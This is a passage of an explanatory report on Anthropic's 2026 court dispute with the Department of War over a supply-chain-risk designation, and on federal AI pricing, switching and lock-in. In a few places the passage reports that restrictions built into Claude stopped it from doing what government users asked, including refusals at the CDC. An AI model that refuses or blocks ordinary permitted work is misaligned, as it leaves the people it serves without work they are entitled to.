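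The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that on April 8 the court refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The Pentagon's exclusion therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic elsewhere.

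In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority held that the restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

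Lin had read the same incidents differently. The best-documented refusals occurred at the CDC, and Anthropic had helped to fix them. The overseas dispute began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a Pentagon software supplier. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

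The majority's reasoning also depends on the unpredictability of AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions also fit ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Unlike their makers, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's term. That refusal is a good reason to buy from another company, but it is weaker evidence for what the statute requires, that Anthropic would "manipulate" its product.

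On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, that the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work, and that the Pentagon acted against the company only after it rejected the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the argument at length.

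Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same two years. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions throughout, so Lin thought the restrictions alone couldn't explain the punishment. Anthropic's final refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement on February 26, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the punishment. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's reading. The majority could cite Hegseth's post, which contained insults but also demanded access for every lawful purpose.

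The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaint, because section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice in an urgent case. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let the company contest the decision. Anthropic received the first notice on March 4 but, according to its brief, didn't receive the formal determination until March 19.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide the free-speech question. At the hearing she had said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says instead that Henderson thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", since the view it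 attributes to her would have supported the majority.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split between the courts. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

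Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

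### Why GSA could sign a new deal

GSA agreed to a new discounted deal with Anthropic in October, within weeks of the Pentagon's win. The deal didn't conflict with that win because Hegseth's determination under section 4713 applies only to the Pentagon's own purchases and to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The President's order had covered GSA and the Treasury, but Lin had ruled that agencies couldn't carry it out.

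A consulting firm that works for both the Treasury and the Pentagon can therefore use Claude on its Treasury projects but not on its Pentagon work. In August the government was still defending the February orders and refusing to agree to a ban on them, so a successful appeal against Lin's ruling could put Anthropic's civilian sales at risk again.

### GSA's draft AI clause

GSA's March 2026 draft clause for the Multiple Award Schedule would give agencies the right to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. That is close to the Pentagon's term, but the draft also covers the model's answers and the agency's data.

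The rules on answers come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which set two "unbiased AI" principles for the language models that agencies buy: models should be truthful, including about what is uncertain, and ideologically neutral. The data terms would stop suppliers from training their models on government data. That ban is fairly easy to write down, but people disagree about what a neutral answer is, so a supplier could breach the neutrality rule over a matter of opinion.

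GSA later revised the draft, and industry was still objecting to it in August.

Most civilian agencies have no use for autonomous weapons, so under such a clause Anthropic's limit on surveillance would matter more to them than its limit on weapons. The Department of Homeland Security and other law-enforcement agencies also buy through GSA, and a right to any lawful use could bring them into the same argument that Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

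## Prices, switching and dependence

The cheap ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals that had attracted agencies were due to end on September 30, 2026. In August, while suppliers were objecting to GSA's draft clause, agencies had no public information about what they would pay in October.

### From a flat fee to a meter

OpenAI announced new prices first. On September 10 it replaced its $1 offer with consumption pricing, under which an agency pays for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. GSA announced a 50% discount with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic followed on October 27, four days before its own extended offer ended. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports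 a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum.

Google and xAI still charge a flat fee, according to GSA's price page. Google has extended its offer twice, and Will reports that the second extension appeared on GSA's website two days after the offer lapsed.

| Product | Price in early December 2026 | Ends | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens, no licence fee | December 31, 2028 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
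| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 14, 2027 | Federal agencies |
| USAi | Platform fee plus the cost of usage | No date listed | Federal agencies |

Under a flat fee, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. That cost is small when staff ask a chatbot a few questions a week, but much larger with a coding agent, which may reread the same files for hours. OpenAI's new offer includes its coding agent, Codex. Metering passes the cost of heavy use to the agency, though the agency no longer pays for unused accounts. GSA's Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, called the change "the next logical step" now that agencies use AI in their regular work.

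In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected companies to show at renewal how much each agency had used, what that usage had cost to serve and what they wanted to earn. The public terms, however, contain only a percentage off a list price that the supplier sets. GSA describes this as "stable, discounted pricing", but a fixed percentage discount doesn't keep the bill stable if the list price rises.

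USAi also stopped being free in September. GSA now charges agencies the cost of the models plus a platform fee, but it did not answer a request for specifics, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA's Ryan Palmer says the platform still passes OneGov savings on to agencies. Whether USAi is good value depends on the size of the fee and how much staff time an agency would otherwise spend getting its own security approval.

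### What the meter costs an agency

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff and each uses a million tokens a month, of which the model reads 900,000 and writes 100,000. Even modest use can reach a million tokens, because a model typically rereads a document each time someone asks about it. Asking ten questions about a 40-page report uses around 270,000 tokens, so doing this for three reports a month accounts for most of the million.

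Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 at a list price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Applying both discounts to that price isolates their effect, although OpenAI's prices differ and newer models may cost more or less. At that price, each person's use costs $4.20 a month before any discount.

The last column assumes that a tenth of the staff use ten times as much as everyone else.

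| Yearly token cost for 10,000 staff | Everyone uses the same amount | A tenth use ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $504,000 | $957,600 |
| 40% off, as for Claude | $302,400 | $574,560 |
| 50% off, as for ChatGPT | $252,000 | $478,800 |
| Original flat offer | $1 | $1 |

The flat price under Anthropic's old offer may have been $10,000 rather than $1. By August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed Claude at "$1 per User", which matched the later press reports of a per-user price.

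The metered bill is modest for an organization of this size, at about $25 to $30 per person a year if use is spread evenly. OpenAI's licence waiver saves far more here than its token discount, since 10,000 licences at $15 a month each would cost $1.8 million a year.

The bill is hard to predict. A thousand heavy users nearly double it and account for 53% of the new total. If they are programmers running agents and use a hundred times as much as their colleagues, the yearly cost at half price is about $2.7 million. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester warned in August that "a small group of power users" can drive a disproportionate share of costs. Gartner, another research firm, blames suppliers for explaining too little about how they count and bill tokens.

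Agencies have fixed annual budgets, so heavy use in spring could force them to ration by August. GSA advises them to set usage limits and review consumption regularly. Limits protect the budget, but they first restrict the heaviest users, who may be getting the most from the tools.

### Testing the $1.4 billion saving

In its September announcement, GSA said that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA didn't say what prices it used to calculate the savings. Its OneGov catalogue describes most other discounts as percentages off standard or list prices, so the AI figure may be the list price of everything on offer minus the dollar or so that agencies paid.

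List price is a poor baseline for measuring savings on a product that many agencies might not have bought. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, gave a better test in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, saying that a deal is good if the buyer gets something it needs "for less than you were willing to pay for it". According to GSA, many agencies had had little contact with AI before the offers and wanted to experiment. Few would have bought licences for their whole staff at full price, so agencies' real savings are probably well below $1.4 billion.

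The 3.5 million figure also measures access rather than use. It exceeds the roughly two million federal civilian employees outside the Postal Service, so it must include military staff or count some people more than once. In May, Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for IT products, said that more than 120 orders had provided "availability" to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI likewise said in its September announcement that more than a million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT. A month earlier, a spokesperson had called a similar number "users", but that count included state and local governments.

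More than three million people can use GenAI.mil, but only about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. If civilian staff used it at the same rate, 3.5 million people with access would include around 600,000 regular users.

A White House memorandum on IT contracts, M-26-10, may lead to better data. According to GovCIO's *White House Memo Centralizes IT Contract Oversight Under CIOs*, it requires future contracts to give the government pricing and usage data that agencies can share. GSA could use those figures to calculate the saving per person who actually used a tool.

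### The argument over cheap trials

GSA defends the offers by saying that agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase. Stanton also argues that when agencies buy separately, the government loses bargaining power and gets inconsistent terms. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, agreed, calling his agency's use of a OneGov deal for Amazon's cloud services a "no-brainer". Brian Peltier of the Social Security Administration expected faster purchasing to help the agency modernize.

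Having several suppliers also helped, as the companies undercut one another and prices fell with nearly every new AI deal in 2025. An agency could try ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for less than $3 in total. Lawrence Hale, a GSA technology official, said the GSA had put time limits on the early offers so that it could assess demand and performance before deciding what to do next.

Critics think suppliers set low prices to make agencies dependent on their products. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, said that suppliers wanted agencies to build "infrastructure and workflows" around their products, so that leaving would take too much effort once prices rose. Murphy answers that an agency paying full price would face the same integration costs. That is true, but it would also be more likely to ask whether the product was worth integrating.

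Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, says in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that most people stay with a tool because moving is "such a pain". Tillipman would "weep" at having to destroy a personal Claude account with projects in it. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost, expecting to recover the money later.

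Ask Sage, the rival that protested against the first $1 deals, objected that they offered very low first-year prices without clear prices for later years, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Later prices did prove uncertain. In late August 2026 the reseller Carahsoft was telling Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price, and its ChatGPT page referred to prices based on the number of users. Two weeks later OpenAI announced token pricing instead.

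*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI offers with the "free" cybersecurity upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Microsoft's upgrades left agencies tied to its products after the free period ended.

In the first AI renewals, GSA obtained discounts of 40% and 50% for more than two years, without minimum purchases. These terms were better than critics had feared. Tillipman had written that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", but some evidently did. It is hard to say how much, because large private customers also negotiate discounts, and Google and xAI haven't yet shown what they will charge after their flat fees end.

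### What replacing Claude took

President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology tested how easily agencies could switch. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cut most staff off from Claude within a weekend. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an email from the following Monday telling them they could no longer log in and should move to other approved tools. ChatGPT and Gemini were already available. The FDA's own AI platform, Elsa, had Gemini installed alongside Claude, and the agency began making Gemini the main model.

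Retraining people was harder. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee considered Claude far better than the alternatives for analysing scientific studies. This is the account of one anonymous person with a strong preference, and much of the reviewers' prompting skill would presumably carry over to Gemini. But they would still have to check whether a different model analysed clinical studies as reliably.

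The test was also short for civilian agencies. GSA restored Claude on April 3, five weeks after removing it, after a court blocked the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The Pentagon needed longer than HHS, which is unsurprising because software on classified networks needs security clearance and testing with the systems around it, while an office worker can quickly open another chatbot. Under the phase-out summarized by the law firm Goodwin (2026), the Pentagon was to keep relying for up to six months on a supplier it had just called a national-security risk. In September, it still had to move about a tenth of its classified Claude work, and it has not published the cost of the move.

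### HHS asks to keep Claude

HHS later went back to Claude, giving notice on October 19 that it planned to buy Claude services without an open competition, as a stopgap while it prepared one. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department considered Claude the only product that could meet its needs for chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls.

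ChatGPT and Gemini can do those things too. HHS had sent its staff to both in March, and it had been the first agency to accept OpenAI's $1 offer. HHS's argument works only because it defined the need as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which no other company can supply. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and said that avoiding the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

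On a more sympathetic reading, HHS had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, and a forced move followed by a competition could have made it switch twice within a year. The department plans to choose several suppliers in that competition and order from them as needed. Still, the notice is the best evidence so far that a near-free trial can make a product hard to give up, even in a department that has alternatives and has already gone without the product for a time.

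### The rules against lock-in

The White House had anticipated this problem in April 2025, four months before the first $1 offer, when its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memo tells agencies to consider whether they can move their data and connect different systems, to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It asks them to look for obstacles to leaving when they test a product, and to write licences that don't lock them in. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, it also recommends contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and making prices transparent.

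These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to options to extend older contracts after that date. GSA had announced all four original offers by then, which weakened the rules' effect. The 2026 renewals are more likely to be covered, depending on how GSA and the agencies arranged them.

M-25-22 also excludes AI bought as part of a national security system, a category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. It therefore does not cover the Pentagon's classified work, where replacing Claude took longest.

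Even where the rules apply, they help an agency move its data more than its staff's habits. The agency can demand its files and chat histories in a standard format, but it can't take a supplier's proprietary model with it, and no contract clause will transfer a reviewer's sense of when Claude is likely to be wrong.

### One supplier or the whole group

The government's dependence on any single company looks moderate. HHS had substitutes ready immediately, and the Pentagon replaced most of its classified Claude work in about seven months. The Pentagon has since signed classified-network agreements with eight companies, which should make another switch less disruptive. USAi can also make changing models easier because staff keep the same platform. But GSA can remove a model for every agency on the platform with one decision, as it did with Claude in February.

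Agencies depend more on the vendors as a group than on any one of them. When Claude became unavailable, HHS directed staff to OpenAI and Google instead of having them work without AI. Staff might keep using AI even if agencies withdrew all the tools. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI that their organization hadn't approved.

Having several suppliers protects an agency if one fails or raises its price. It gives less protection if they all move to metering, as OpenAI and Anthropic did within seven weeks of each other. The main way to avoid that risk is to run models that the government can host itself. GSA has a deal with Meta for its openly available models, and the Pentagon had built its own AI tools before GenAI.mil. Those options would give the government more control, but it would have to pay for the computers and staff and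 accept whatever gap in quality remained.

### How little the contracts matter to the companies

Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). The $200 million ceiling on its two-year Pentagon agreement equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue, and the $1,999,998 in HigherGov's record equals about 0.01%. When the Pentagon made the award in 2025, the ceiling equaled about 14% of a quarter's revenue, so the agreement would have mattered much more to Anthropic then.

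Civilian sales would add little to Anthropic's revenue at ordinary levels of use. If all 3.5 million people in GSA's count used Claude as much as the staff in the even-use example, Anthropic would earn about $106 million a year after the discount, or around 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue. Heavy use of agents could raise the figure many times over.

GSA says that more than $100 billion in annual federal IT spending gives it bargaining power, though most of that money is spent on things other than AI. GSA can bargain with Google over cloud services and office software as well as Gemini, but it has much less business to offer or withhold when it deals with a company that mainly sells AI models.

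The companies also want government customers because a federal deal is good advertising and can lead to larger markets. OpenAI's new offer is open to a public-sector workforce of about 23 million. Staff who learn one product at work may also ask for it in their next job. These benefits help explain why GSA could get large discounts despite being a small customer, and why three of the four companies accepted the Pentagon's terms for contracts that were small by their standards.

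The Pentagon's strongest threat in its dispute with Anthropic was to cut the company off from other customers. Losing the prototype agreement would barely have affected Anthropic's revenue, but Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with the company could have driven away large commercial customers. That ban had no legal basis, so the government's leverage depends mostly on its ability to switch suppliers. HHS will have some leverage when it opens its competition, if it is willing to move its staff to the winning companies' products.
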